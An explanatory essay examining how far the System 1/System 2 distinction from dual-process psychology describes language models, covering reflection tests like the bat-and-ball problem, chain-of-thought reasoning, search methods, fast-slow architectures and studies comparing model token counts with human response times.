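# System 1 and System 2 as descriptions of language models: what the analogy explains and where it fails

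## Two kinds of thinking in people, and how a language model answers

System 1 and System 2 are the popular names for two kinds of human thinking. System 1 is fast, automatic and effortless, while System 2 is slow and effortful and works step by step. The names come from dual-process theory, a family of psychological theories that divide thinking this way. AI researchers have borrowed them for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Usually, System 1 refers to a model's immediate reply and System 2 to the long reasoning that some models write before replying. Whether the names explain anything about language models depends on what psychologists mean by them and on what a model computes when it answers.

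### From a card puzzle to a bestseller

Modern dual-process theory grew out of a puzzle that most people get wrong. In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The right answer is A and 7, because only a card with an A and a number other than 3 can break the rule. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, report that around 10% of people choose those two cards. Most choose A alone, or A and 3, the cards the rule mentions.

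Jonathan Evans worked on this task with Wason in the 1970s. People who had merely picked the cards named in the rule would explain their choice by appealing to the logic of the task. In 1975, Wason and Evans proposed that one process made the choice and another supplied the reasons. So the theory allowed from the start that a fluent explanation may have played no part in producing the answer it explains.

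Other psychologists made similar distinctions, often without knowing of each other's work. In 1996, Steven Sloman distinguished an associative system, which works by similarity and past co-occurrence, from a rule-based one. His main evidence was that people can find an intuitive answer compelling even while knowing a rule that refutes it. In his account, the two systems run in parallel and compete. Evans and Stanovich instead favour what they call a default-interventionist account, in which the fast process produces a default answer that the slow process may replace. Kahneman's account has the same structure.

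By the end of the 1990s the field had about a dozen such theories, each with its own terms. *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition* (Evans, 2008) lists fourteen pairs of labels, including experiential and rational, reflexive and reflective, and impulsive and reflective. Keith Stanovich coined "System 1" and "System 2" in 1999 because he wanted bland names that would let him group the theories without favoring any of them. He and Richard West used the terms in their work on why some people solve problems like Wason's and most do not.

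*Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, introduced the names System 1 and System 2 to the general public. Kahneman illustrates System 2 with the product 17 × 24. A reader sees at once that this is multiplication and that 123 is too small to be the answer, but finding the exact answer, 408, takes a procedure learned at school, with several steps and the effort of remembering one partial result while computing the next. System 1 covers tasks that need no such effort, such as reading a billboard, hearing hostility in a voice or answering 2 + 2. It also covers some highly skilled performances, such as a chess master seeing a strong move. Kahneman says that people accept System 1's output with little or no change most of the time.

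In the book's first chapter, which *Scientific American* reprinted as *Of 2 Minds*, Kahneman warned that the two systems are "fictitious characters" and that no part of the brain is home to either. People who borrow his terms tend to omit this warning. He compares "System 2 calculates products" with "The butler steals the petty cash". The butler's theft explains why the cash is missing, but the other sentence doesn't explain how anybody multiplies. Kahneman meant the System 2 sentence as "a description, not an explanation", a shorthand for the facts that mental arithmetic is voluntary, takes effort, goes with dilated pupils and shouldn't be done while turning left into traffic. The shorthand works because readers know which facts it stands for. The facts about pupils and driving don't apply to a language model, so anyone who uses the shorthand for a model needs to say what it stands for there.

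### What defines each kind, and what only tends to go with it

The best source for such a list is Evans and Stanovich's 2013 paper, a reply to critics. It was the second most cited of all papers published in Sage journals that year, according to Social Science Space's *Paper to Advance Debate on Dual-Process Theories Genuinely Advanced Debate* (2024). By then both men had stopped using the terms "System 1" and "System 2", which suggest that exactly two systems in the brain are responsible for thinking. They write instead of Type 1 and Type 2 processes, and allow that each type may depend on many different systems.

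Their main proposal is to define the types by only a few of the attributes on the long lists, and to treat the rest as correlates, features that often occur with a type but don't have to.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Autonomous; does not require working memory | Requires working memory; cognitive decoupling and mental simulation |
| Typical correlates | Fast, parallel, high capacity, nonconscious, associative, biased responses, independent of cognitive ability | Slow, serial, limited capacity, conscious, rule-based, correct responses, correlated with cognitive ability |

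A process is autonomous if it runs whenever its trigger appears, without needing higher control. For example, a person who knows English cannot look at a short English sentence and choose not to understand it. Working memory is the small store in which people hold and rearrange whatever they are attending to, such as the partial results in 17 × 24. Cognitive decoupling means keeping a supposition separate from one's beliefs, so that one can reason from it without coming to believe it. Someone working out what she would do if she missed her train must reason as if she had missed it while still expecting to catch it. *Defining features versus incidental correlates of Type 1 and Type 2 processing* names the ability to sustain this separation as the key feature of Type 2. Evans has put more weight on working memory and Stanovich on decoupling, but they regard the definitions as compatible because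 decoupling uses working memory.

Speed and accuracy are only correlates of the two types of thinking, and exceptions are more common than popular accounts suggest. A person can apply an explicit rule quickly and carelessly and still be doing Type 2 thinking, and applying a rule that once took effort becomes Type 1 after enough practice. Type 1 processes do well wherever practice has supplied good cues, while Type 2 processes can produce biases of their own, for instance when someone searches selectively for arguments that support a conclusion they already like. Evans and Stanovich say that perhaps the most persistent fallacy about such theories is that Type 1 processes cause all bad thinking and Type 2 processes always give correct answers. A model that becomes slower, more sequential and more accurate when it writes out its reasoning has therefore shown three correlates of Type 2 thinking,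 but not yet a defining feature.

The usual way to show that a defining feature is at work in people is to obstruct it and see what remains. In experiments by Evans, Barston and Pollard from 1983, participants judged whether conclusions followed from premises. Some conclusions were believable and some were not, independently of whether the argument was valid.

| Argument | Share who accepted it as valid |
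|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 89% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 56% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 71% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 10% |

Both logic and belief affect people's answers. Later experimenters had participants do the same task under time pressure or while holding other material in memory. Logical accuracy fell and the influence of belief grew. Evans and Stanovich argue that if the extra burden had only made the task harder, people should have guessed more, which would have weakened both influences. They infer that the burden disabled one process and left another running. Critics of the two-systems picture dispute this inference.

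### The bat and the ball

The best-known test problem in this literature is about a bat and a ball. Together they cost $1.10, and the bat is $1.00 more expensive than the ball. The task is to find the price of the ball.

The answer that springs to mind is 10 cents. It fails a simple check, since a ball at 10 cents makes the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. For the right answer, let *b* be the price of the ball in dollars. The bat then costs *b* + 1.00, and the two together cost

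*b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2*b* = 0.10, and *b* = 0.05.

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. Kahneman reports that more than half of the students at Harvard, MIT and Princeton who tried the problem gave the tempting answer, 10 cents, as did more than 80% at less selective universities. The economist Shane Frederick, who worked on the problem with him, inferred that everyone who gave this answer had not checked it, even though checking takes only a few seconds. On the default-interventionist account, System 1 produced 10 cents as the default answer and System 2 did not intervene to correct it.

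Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, combined the bat-and-ball problem with two others to make the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the test-taker must work out how long 100 machines take to make 100. The intuitive answer is 100 minutes, but the correct answer is five. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and the test-taker must work out when it covered half. The intuitive answer is day 24, but the correct answer is day 47. Frederick intended the test to measure the ability or disposition to resist reporting the first response that comes to mind. The problems also require some skill with numbers, so it is less clear what the test measures in practice.

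The Cognitive Reflection Test appeals to researchers who study language models because each item has one specific wrong answer that marks a failure to reflect, which makes an error more informative than a random slip. A correct answer is less informative, because the respondent may have seen the test before. By some estimates, around half of research participants have, and they score higher. The bat-and-ball problem in particular has been studied extensively. *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* describes a 2023 follow-up by Meyer and Frederick with 59 studies and over 73,000 participants. Language models learn from this kind of text, so a model that replies "5 cents" may be reproducing a familiar solution. To learn more than that, researchers have to change the wording and the numbers.

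### How a language model answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts the user's text, called the prompt, into tokens and passes them through a network with a fixed number of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before. The network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. One run through the network is called a forward pass. A separate, simple step called sampling then picks a token at random, roughly in proportion to these probabilities, so it does not always pick the most probable one. The program adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating until it produces a token that marks the end.

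Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a handbook for engineers, gives the standard formula. For a prompt *x*, the probability of a three-token reply is

p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂).

The model computes each factor in one forward pass, which takes in all the preceding tokens, including those the model has just produced. A 500-token reply takes 500 passes.

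Suppose a user enters the bat-and-ball problem and asks for a bare number. The first token of the reply, which comes from a single pass over the prompt, then largely determines the answer. If that pass gives "5" a probability of 0.6 and "10" a probability of 0.4 (invented figures), the same model with the same prompt will sometimes be right and sometimes wrong. One reply is therefore poor evidence of what a model tends to do. Roitman calculates how many runs are needed to estimate the probability of a "yes" to a yes-or-no question. In the worst case, at 95% confidence, it takes 97 runs to get within ten percentage points and 9,604 to get within one.

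If the user asks for the working first, the model writes something like "let the ball cost b", then the equation, then "2b = 0.10", and only then the answer. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. The same network still runs in the same way, once per token, but when it produces the answer, its input contains "2b = 0.10" as well as the original puzzle, which makes "5" a far more likely continuation. The chain also lets the model carry out more computing steps in sequence than a single pass through the network allows. A person who multiplies on paper gains something similar from writing down the partial products.

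Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. A base model can already continue a worked solution, since its training text contains many. A reasoning model has been trained further to write a long chain of thought before answering, even when the user doesn't ask for one. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, often just by checking the final answer, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of output become more probable. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples of reasoning models. Many reasoning models also let the user set a thinking budget, which is a limit or effort level for the chain of thought, though the number of tokens the model uses may differ from it.

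### Producing several answers and picking one

Another way to use more computation on a question is to produce several candidate answers and select one. This is search over outputs, and it has three common forms.

The simplest method is majority voting, in which a program samples several replies from the model and returns the most frequent answer. Suppose the program samples five independent replies to the bat-and-ball problem, and every wrong reply is "10 cents". If each reply has a 60% chance of being right, voting raises the chance to about 68%. If each reply has only a 40% chance, voting lowers it to about 32%. Voting reinforces whichever answer the model already gives most often, and that may well be the wrong one when a problem has one strongly tempting wrong answer.

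Best-of-n replaces the vote with a score. The model produces *n* candidates, a scoring program rates each, and the highest-rated one becomes the answer. The scorer may be another trained model or, where the problem allows, an exact check, such as adding the two prices and comparing the total with $1.10. With an exact check, one correct candidate is enough. For the model that is right 40% of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer among five is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Researchers call the equivalent figure for a set of problems pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of *k* sampled answers solves. The difference between 32% with voting and 92% with an exact check comes entirely from the selection method, since both use the same model and the same five samples.

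Tree search selects among solutions while they are still incomplete. The model proposes several possible next steps, a scorer rates them, and the program extends the promising ones and drops the rest. If a branch doesn't lead to a solution, the program can return to an earlier point and try another. A well-known version is called "tree of thoughts".

These methods all use extra computing time, but they differ in whether they involve deliberation. Deliberation, in the sense that matters here, is a process in which intermediate results affect later steps and can change the answer. The five samples in a majority vote don't influence one another. Each may contain reasoning, but the vote adds none. In a tree search, by contrast, the rating of a half-finished solution determines what the model writes next. A chain of thought could be of either kind, and the text looks the same in both cases. Writing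 the equation may lead the model to answer "5", or the model may have been going to answer "5" regardless of the algebra, much as Wason's participants gave logical reasons for cards they had picked on other grounds.

Roitman calls language models "System 2 machines" because they produce text one token at a time and can write out a chain of thought. He means this as an analogy about computing, not a claim about human-like cognition, and it may be good enough for sorting engineering products. But Evans and Stanovich's table lists slow and sequential processing among the correlates, and the defining features are a harder test. A forward pass runs whenever input arrives, which at least resembles autonomy. A chain of thought keeps intermediate results where later passes can use them, which resembles working memory, though it can run to many thousands of tokens and human working memory is tiny.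 It is much less clear what in a model would count as holding a supposition apart from what the model otherwise treats as true. Which of the defining features, if any, do the single pass, the written chain, and a search program built around them each have?

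## Where System 1 and System 2 have been placed in AI systems, and the case for it

AI researchers disagree about which part of a system is the fast one. Some call a neural network System 1 and the search program that calls it System 2. Others apply the terms to two separate models, or to two settings of a single model. They all cite the same psychology, but attributing an error to System 1 means something different in each scheme.

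### A network inside a search

In an early example, *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) taught a program to play Hex, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect a pair of opposite sides. Their System 1 was a neural network that picked a move from the current position without looking ahead. Their System 2 was a tree search that simulated thousands of continuations before choosing.

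In the Expert Iteration algorithm, the network and the search improve each other. The network plays against itself to produce positions, and the search finds a good move in each. The network then trains to imitate the search, and the next round of search uses the improved network to decide which moves to try first. Anthony and colleagues compare this to a human player whose study improves her intuition, which makes her later study more productive.

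The search keeps a score for every move *a* in a position *s* and simulates the highest-scoring move next:

score(s, a) = r(s, a) / n(s, a) + c √(log n(s) / n(s, a)) + w · p(a | s) / (n(s, a) + 1)

Here *n*(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, *r*(s, a) is the sum of their results, and *n*(s) is the number of visits to the position. The first term favors moves that have done well, and the second favors moves that the search has rarely tried. The third favors moves that the network rates highly, where *p*(a | s) is the probability the network gives the move and *w* is a weight, set to 100. A move with a probability of 0.5 gets a bonus of 25 after one simulation but only 0.05 after 999. The network's guess therefore guides the search early on, and the simulation results can outweigh it later.

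Both halves of the loop worked. The search with a network won 97% of its games against the same search without one, even though using the network made it run half as fast. Doubling the number of simulations instead of adding a network gave a win rate of only 56%. A network trained to imitate the plain search won 87 of 162 games against it, so one forward pass was about as good as 10,000 simulations. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, pairs a network with a search in the same way. AlphaZero reached superhuman play in all three games.

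The search in this scheme runs on every move, with no step for deciding whether to think slowly, and calls the network at each position it adds to its tree. This differs from Kahneman's account, in which System 2 mostly accepts what System 1 offers.

### Two solvers and a controller

SOFAI, short for "Slow and Fast AI", is built around that missing decision. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) describes its two kinds of problem-solving program. Fast solvers answer from the system's past experience, in a time that doesn't grow with the size of the problem. Slow solvers reason about the problem at hand and run only when a controller calls them. The paper calls the controller metacognitive, meaning that it monitors and directs the system's own problem-solving.

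A fast solver always goes first and hands the controller an answer with a confidence level. The controller then makes a cheap check. It accepts the answer if there is too little time or memory for anything more, or if the confidence is high enough for the reward at stake. Otherwise it makes a more careful comparison and calls the slow solver only if

expected reward (slow) − expected reward (fast) > expected cost (slow).

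The designers multiply the fast answer's estimated value by the fast solver's confidence to get its expected reward. In a hypothetical example, the value is 10, the confidence is 0.6, and slow solvers have earned 9 on similar tasks. The gain from thinking slowly is then 9 − 6 = 3, so the controller calls the slow solver if the resources it would use are valued at less than 3.

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues expect fast solvers to do better than slow ones on some tasks once the system has enough experience. This agrees with Evans and Stanovich's warning against equating slow thinking with correct thinking. *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (2022) applied the design to navigating constrained environments. In *Fast and Slow Planning* (2023), Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues tried it on planning problems. It solved a wider range of problems than the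 leading planners did, with a trade-off between time and accuracy that the researchers considered acceptable.

Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, used language models as both System 1 and System 2. Their fast solver was Granite 3.3, a small IBM model, with its thinking mode off, and their main slow solver was a small version of DeepSeek-R1. One task was to color the points of a graph so that no two connected points share a color. A program computed the share of connections whose ends had different colors. If the share was below 100%, the program sent Granite a list of the clashing pairs and prompted it to try again. After up to 15 failures, or once the attempts stopped improving, the program called the slow solver.

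On solvable graphs with 25 points, the combined system succeeded 42% of the time and the reasoning model alone 2%. The combined system also repaired 70% of faulty Python programs and 73% of faulty C++ programs, compared with 37% and 40% for the reasoning model alone. The comparison favors the combined system because the reasoning model alone got no error reports. Much of the improvement comes from the checker, which determines with certainty whether an answer is right, whereas people who answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem have no such program to reject their answer.

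The labels also fit this system oddly. Khandelwal and colleagues call Granite System 1, but each new attempt it makes depends on the errors in the last one, so the loop meets the definition of deliberation. In separate trials, they used the same model with thinking switched on as System 2.

### Drawing the line within a language model

The most familiar version of the analogy today treats a direct answer as System 1 and a chain of thought as System 2. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, argue that producing the next word is like System 1 in that it is automatic and runs in one direction through the network. They compare a chain of thought to the notepad a person uses to support System 2 thinking. In the models they studied, either the user's instruction or a tendency learned in training determined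 whether the model answered directly or wrote a chain of thought. Hybrid models such as Granite 3.3 offer this choice as a setting, and a router makes it automatically by sending each question to one of several models or modes.

Tree of Thoughts searches among partial solutions. Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, describe it as a generalization of chain of thought. The slow part is now the search program, outside the language model, and the model's ordinary writing becomes the fast part that supplies the search with ideas. This closely resembles Expert Iteration, with a language model in place of the Hex network.

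Other researchers try to turn the slow process into a fast one, much as a person practices a rule until it becomes automatic. In distillation, a developer runs a slow method on many questions and trains a model to give the resulting answers directly. Ziabari and colleagues cite several such projects. Expert Iteration does the same each time it trains its network on the results of the search.

Roitman calls language models System 2 and uses System 1 for a classifier that returns a single decision, such as whether an email is spam, in one pass. He puts the typical delay at 10 to 70 milliseconds for such a classifier and half a second to five seconds for a language model. In robotics, the labels refer to how often a network runs. In Helix, a humanoid robot controller that the company Figure announced in 2025, System 2 is a large vision-language model that interprets the scene and the instructions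 seven to nine times a second. System 1 is a much smaller network that adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second.

| Scheme | System 1 | System 2 | What switches between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Iteration | Network that picks a move | Tree search that calls the network | Nothing: the search always runs |
| SOFAI | Solver that relies on past experience | Solver that reasons about the current problem | Controller that weighs confidence, reward and cost |
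| SOFAI with language models | Model with thinking off, plus feedback | Reasoning model | Exact checker, after repeated failures |
| Prompting and hybrid models | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Instruction, user setting or router |
| Tree of Thoughts | Model that proposes steps | Search program around the model | Nothing: the search always runs |
| Distillation | Model trained to answer directly | Slower method that supplied the answers | Training, which replaces one with the other |
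| Roitman's handbook | Single-pass classifier | Language model | Router that goes by the classifier's confidence |
| Robot controllers | Small network, many runs a second | Large network, few runs a second | Nothing: both run all the time |

The classification of a forward pass varies from row to row. When it answers a question by itself, it is System 1. In a tree search, it is also one of the steps that make up System 2, and the search needs it to rate positions and half-finished solutions. Khandelwal and colleagues classify a language model that replies in a few sentences, with no chain of thought, as System 1, while Roitman classifies it as System 2.

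The labels are therefore comparative, since a component is slow relative to something else in the same design. A language model can be called System 1 when producing the next word is compared with working through a solution, and System 2 when writing a reply is compared with running a classifier, so the two descriptions are compatible. The labels can still help an engineer lay out a system, but they explain a model's behavior only if they predict more about a component than its speed.

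### The argument for taking the names seriously

Proponents of the analogy argue that people and machines both have limited computing power and face problems that vary greatly in difficulty. Under those conditions, it helps to learn quick answers from experience, spend extra effort where those answers are likely to fail, and turn the results into new quick answers. If people work this way and AI systems also improve when they do, the names "System 1" and "System 2" describe a good solution that both have reached, even if the underlying machinery is entirely different.

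The resemblance to human thinking is more impressive where nobody designed it. SOFAI has a fast part and a slow part because its designers read Kahneman, whereas reasoning models got their long chains of thought from training that rewarded correct answers. In MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the MIT neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko stresses that the people who build such models want correct, robust performance and don't care whether the models work the way people do, so she finds any convergence striking.

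Another argument comes from how language models are built. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, told Hope Reese for *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down* (2023) that these models "do not have internal reasoning loops". They cannot pause before a word to examine an assumption. If so, a model that answers at once should make the same mistakes as a hurried person, and one that writes out its steps should avoid many of them.

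### Errors on reflection tests

Hagendorff and colleagues tested this on ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT with GPT-4 (which they call ChatGPT-4). They wrote 150 new problems in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, so that the models could not repeat published solutions, and gave the same kinds of problem to 455 people. None of the models is current, but the study remains the standard reference for the idea that language models have intuitions.

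The smallest models mostly gave answers that made no sense. Larger models began to give answers that fit the questions, but these were often the tempting wrong ones. Tempting wrong answers made up less than 5% of replies from the early models, 21% from a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and 70% to 90% from the largest versions. People gave them 55% of the time. They became less common again with ChatGPT.

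| Respondent | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003), told to use algebra | 28% | 29% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4, told to give only a short answer | 88% | 10% |

Written reasoning may explain only part of the change. GPT-3 had answered in a phrase or a sentence, while 97% of ChatGPT-3.5's replies and 85% of ChatGPT-4's included some working. When GPT-3 was told to use algebra, it wrote out steps every time and gave the tempting wrong answer 51 percentage points less often. However, correct answers rose by only 23 points. Other mistakes rose by 28, because the model often set up or solved the algebra badly.

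In the most informative condition, Hagendorff and colleagues told the ChatGPT models to answer as briefly as possible without explaining, and none of the replies showed any working. ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before. ChatGPT-4 fell from 95% correct to 88%, and its tempting wrong answers rose from zero to 10%. So on most of these problems, the models didn't need the reasoning they normally wrote. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT had "well developed intuitions", like those of a person who has met many similar puzzles.

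Hagendorff and colleagues then tried to give GPT-3 such intuitions by showing it solved examples before each question. Two examples raised its accuracy on the machines-and-widgets type of problem from 2% to 92%, and 30 examples raised its accuracy on the bat-and-ball type from zero to 78%. However, all the bat-and-ball problems can be solved the same way, by subtracting the known difference from the total and halving the result. A model can learn that formula from examples without becoming more reflective, and the researchers acknowledge that ChatGPT's training probably included enough similar problems to have this effect.

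The other half of the study used trick questions with a false assumption. The classic example asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, when it was Noah who did. Memorized formulas are a less likely explanation for these results because the questions share no formula. GPT-3 fell for 72% of them, counting only cases where a follow-up question showed that it knew the relevant fact. ChatGPT-3.5 answered 74% correctly and ChatGPT-4 88%. Advising GPT-3 to think carefully and look for invalid assumptions raised its correct answers from 18% to 54%.

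The study supports the analogy less than its title suggests. Hagendorff and colleagues classify GPT-3's tempting errors as System 1 because, they argue, a model that writes no steps has no other way to answer. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT's correct short answers are System 1 too. The label then applies whether a model falls into the trap or avoids it, so it could not have been used to predict which would happen. Defenders can rightly reply that human intuition also produces both novices' blunders and chess masters' strong moves. But that means a right answer on a reflection test is no evidence of System 2, in a model or in a person. Hagendorff and colleagues themselves say that they use words like "intuition" for brevity, without equating the model's processes with human ones.

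### Training a model towards each style

Ziabari and colleagues trained one version of a model to prefer intuitive answers and another to prefer analytical ones, then compared the results. They used 2,000 questions based on ten mental shortcuts from Kahneman's book, each with an intuitive answer and an analytical one, both acceptable. GPT-4o wrote most of the material from examples by cognitive scientists, who then checked it and revised about a fifth.

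The analytical answers were at first much longer, so a model trained on them might have learned only to write more. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o adjust the answers until both kinds averaged between 82 and 84 tokens. System 1 and System 2 therefore refer to styles of reasoning in this experiment, and neither is faster in the training data, since the answers are about equally long.

They tested the models on 13 existing benchmarks. These are some of the results for Llama 3, a small open model from Meta, under one of the two training methods.

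| Benchmark | Trained towards System 1 | Original model | Trained towards System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 80.8% | 82.5% | 89.9% |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 77.2% | 90.7% | 94.4% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 77.0% | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 68.2% | 67.6% | 60.9% |
| SIQA (common sense) | 72.2% | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| COM2SENSE (common sense) | 80.0% | 79.0% | 76.4% |

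The analytical style did better on arithmetic and the intuitive style on common sense, much as the analogy would suggest. But training towards System 1 raised this model's common-sense scores by about one point over the original, while training towards System 2 lowered four of the five by two to seven points. The result is better evidence that an analytical style can hurt common-sense performance than that an intuitive style helps it.

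Some of the harm may come from how the benchmarks score answers. When asked what a kindergarten teacher does before nap time, the analytical model chose "encourage quiet behavior", and the expected answer was "tell a story". The model's answer is cautious, which is hardly a failure of reasoning, but only the typical answer is scored as correct.

Ziabari and colleagues also trained seven models on mixtures of the two kinds of answer. Accuracy changed steadily with the proportions, and they conclude that reasoning in language models lies on a continuous spectrum. Average accuracy can't establish this, because a model with two separate modes, using one on 30% of questions and the other on 70%, would also score somewhere in between. One would have to look at individual answers to tell whether a model has two modes or a continuous range.

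Their last experiment adds a router that needs no further training. For each question, both models write an answer, and the router measures how uncertain each was from token to token. It then computes

R = w × (average uncertainty) + (1 − w) × (variance of the uncertainty)

after scaling both quantities so that the models are comparable, and picks the answer with the lower R. With *w* = 0.4, this beat the original Llama model on 12 of the 13 benchmarks. The two styles must therefore succeed on partly different questions, and the models' own probabilities carry some information about which style suits which question. But the router chooses between two finished answers, so it has already paid for the slow one. SOFAI's controller, and presumably a person, has to decide before making the effort.

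### Human time and model tokens

Slow thinking takes people longer on harder problems. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea Gregor de Varda, Fedorenko and colleagues tested whether the same holds for reasoning models. They gave people and models the same problems of seven types, from arithmetic to puzzles with colored grids. They timed people's responses but counted the tokens in the models' chains of thought, because a model's running time depends mostly on the hardware. MIT News reports that the problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, and the grid puzzles took the most of both.

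Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report how closely the time people spent on problems tracked the number of tokens DeepSeek-R1 used. The correlation (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one) averaged 0.57 among problems of the same type and was 0.97 across types, though the second figure is based on only seven points. The pattern also appears outside puzzles. *AI reasoning effort predicts human decision time in content moderation* (2025) asked people and models which of two posts more likely broke a hate speech policy, using pairs drawn from 210,000 synthetic social media posts. The length of the models' reasoning predicted how long people took to decide.

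Critics replied that a correlation can't show that the tokens serve the same function as human thinking time. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the reasoning in GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and in one condition removed it. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six tasks. The model also used about as many tokens to add one-digit numbers as to add two-digit numbers, which people find harder. Vankov and colleagues suspect that models learn to write at length about hard problems because their training data pairs such problems with long solutions.

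The experiment is a fair test of whether the tokens were necessary, and on these tasks they mostly were not. This may not refute the comparison, though, because the problems may be easy enough for a large model to solve in a single pass. Removing the reasoning would then make no difference, even if reasoning is essential on harder problems.

Hu and Wang then ran two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort to see whether the match with human times depended on the setting. The correlation across task types stayed at about 0.89 at all three levels. But the effort setting hardly changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, the high setting produced about as many tokens as the low one. Hu and Wang say in their methods section that a stable correlation would be uninformative in that case, so it is hard to see why they later treat the stability as support. Their statistical test was also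 inconclusive. It favored "no difference" by a little over two to one, and the conventional threshold for moderate evidence is three to one.

Their analysis of arithmetic is more persuasive. They compared easier and harder problems, such as those with and without carrying, or with two numbers and with three. The models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the problem was written in digits but not when it was in words, and the larger of the two models showed the same difference. The result of 47 out of 48 need not contradict the finding about one-digit and two-digit sums, since Hu and Wang counted the direction of each difference, however small.

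They also cite earlier work by Hu and colleagues that bears on Vankov's explanation. When developers trained smaller models to copy a larger model's written reasoning, the average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. If long solutions in the training data were enough to produce the match, the smaller models should have kept it. Reinforcement learning seems to matter, perhaps because a model that has to find its own solutions learns how much reasoning each kind of problem needs. Hu and Wang therefore describe the allocation of tokens as compiled during training, meaning that the model has already learned how much to write and may not be judging the difficulty of each new problem.

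This evidence supports two systems in particular less than it might seem, because human response times also track what happens inside a single forward pass. The Decoder's *Transformer models show surprising parallels to human thinking, study finds* reports that researchers measured how the computation develops from layer to layer before a model reaches an answer. In five studies, these measurements improved predictions of people's errors and of how demanding they found the task. If human response times track both the length of a model's chain of thought and the work done in one pass, they can't be used to distinguish the slow system from the fast one. They may only show that the same things tend to be hard for people and models.

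The results by task type support the same conclusion. In Hu and Wang's data, the models used the fewest tokens on arithmetic, which Kahneman uses to illustrate System 2. They used the most on a task called intuitive reasoning, which consists of short stories about causes. The stories may simply take longer to read and discuss, in which case token counts measure something other than deliberation.

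### What the analogy has to predict

Some of the evidence for the analogy is also what we would expect if extra computation simply improves performance. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave people and models a task that involved gathering evidence and then drawing a conclusion from it. Extended reasoning was the main determinant of strong performance, with large gains in drawing conclusions. This result is useful for anyone building such a system, but explaining it doesn't require two kinds of thinking. If the analogy is more than a metaphor, an engineer should be able to learn something from knowing which system a process belongs to that they couldn't learn from the token count.

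One such prediction is that, if models resemble people under time pressure, blocking their written reasoning should bring back the tempting error in particular. A plain shortage of computation should instead produce mistakes of many kinds. ChatGPT-4 behaved as the analogy predicts, but ChatGPT-3.5 showed no significant drop in accuracy when its reasoning was blocked. Experiments that vary thinking budgets on bias problems test this prediction on newer models.

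The analogy also predicts that reasoning can hurt performance. Psychologists have found tasks on which people do worse when they stop to think, and *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025) reports that chain of thought can lower models' performance on tasks of this sort. This is among the better evidence for the analogy because the researchers used the human results to choose which tasks to test. Someone who knew only that reasoning adds computation would have had little reason to pick them.

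Practice is a weaker test of the analogy. If slow thinking trains fast thinking, a skill should remain when the slow process is removed, as it did for the Hex network and for GPT-3 after its solved examples. But any system that learns by imitation would show this, whether or not it has anything like two systems.

The hardest prediction to meet is that a model with something like System 2 should use it when its first answer is likely to be wrong, without relying on a user's setting or an outside checker. Psychologists disagree about how people do this. Reasoning models do write more on harder problems, but they could do that by recognizing the type of problem. A better test would compare two versions of the bat-and-ball problem with the same arithmetic, only one of which has a tempting wrong answer. The two versions should take about the same number of tokens if the amount of calculation sets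 the length of the reasoning, but the one with the tempting answer should take more if the model is detecting a conflict between a quick answer and a rule.

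## The view that the labels only name how much computation is done, and in what order

A simpler account, which uses no psychology, is that a chain of thought helps because it lets a model carry out more computing steps in a row than a single forward pass allows. Only some problems need those extra steps. On this view, someone who knows how many steps the model can take and how many the problem needs learns nothing more from hearing that the model is using System 2.

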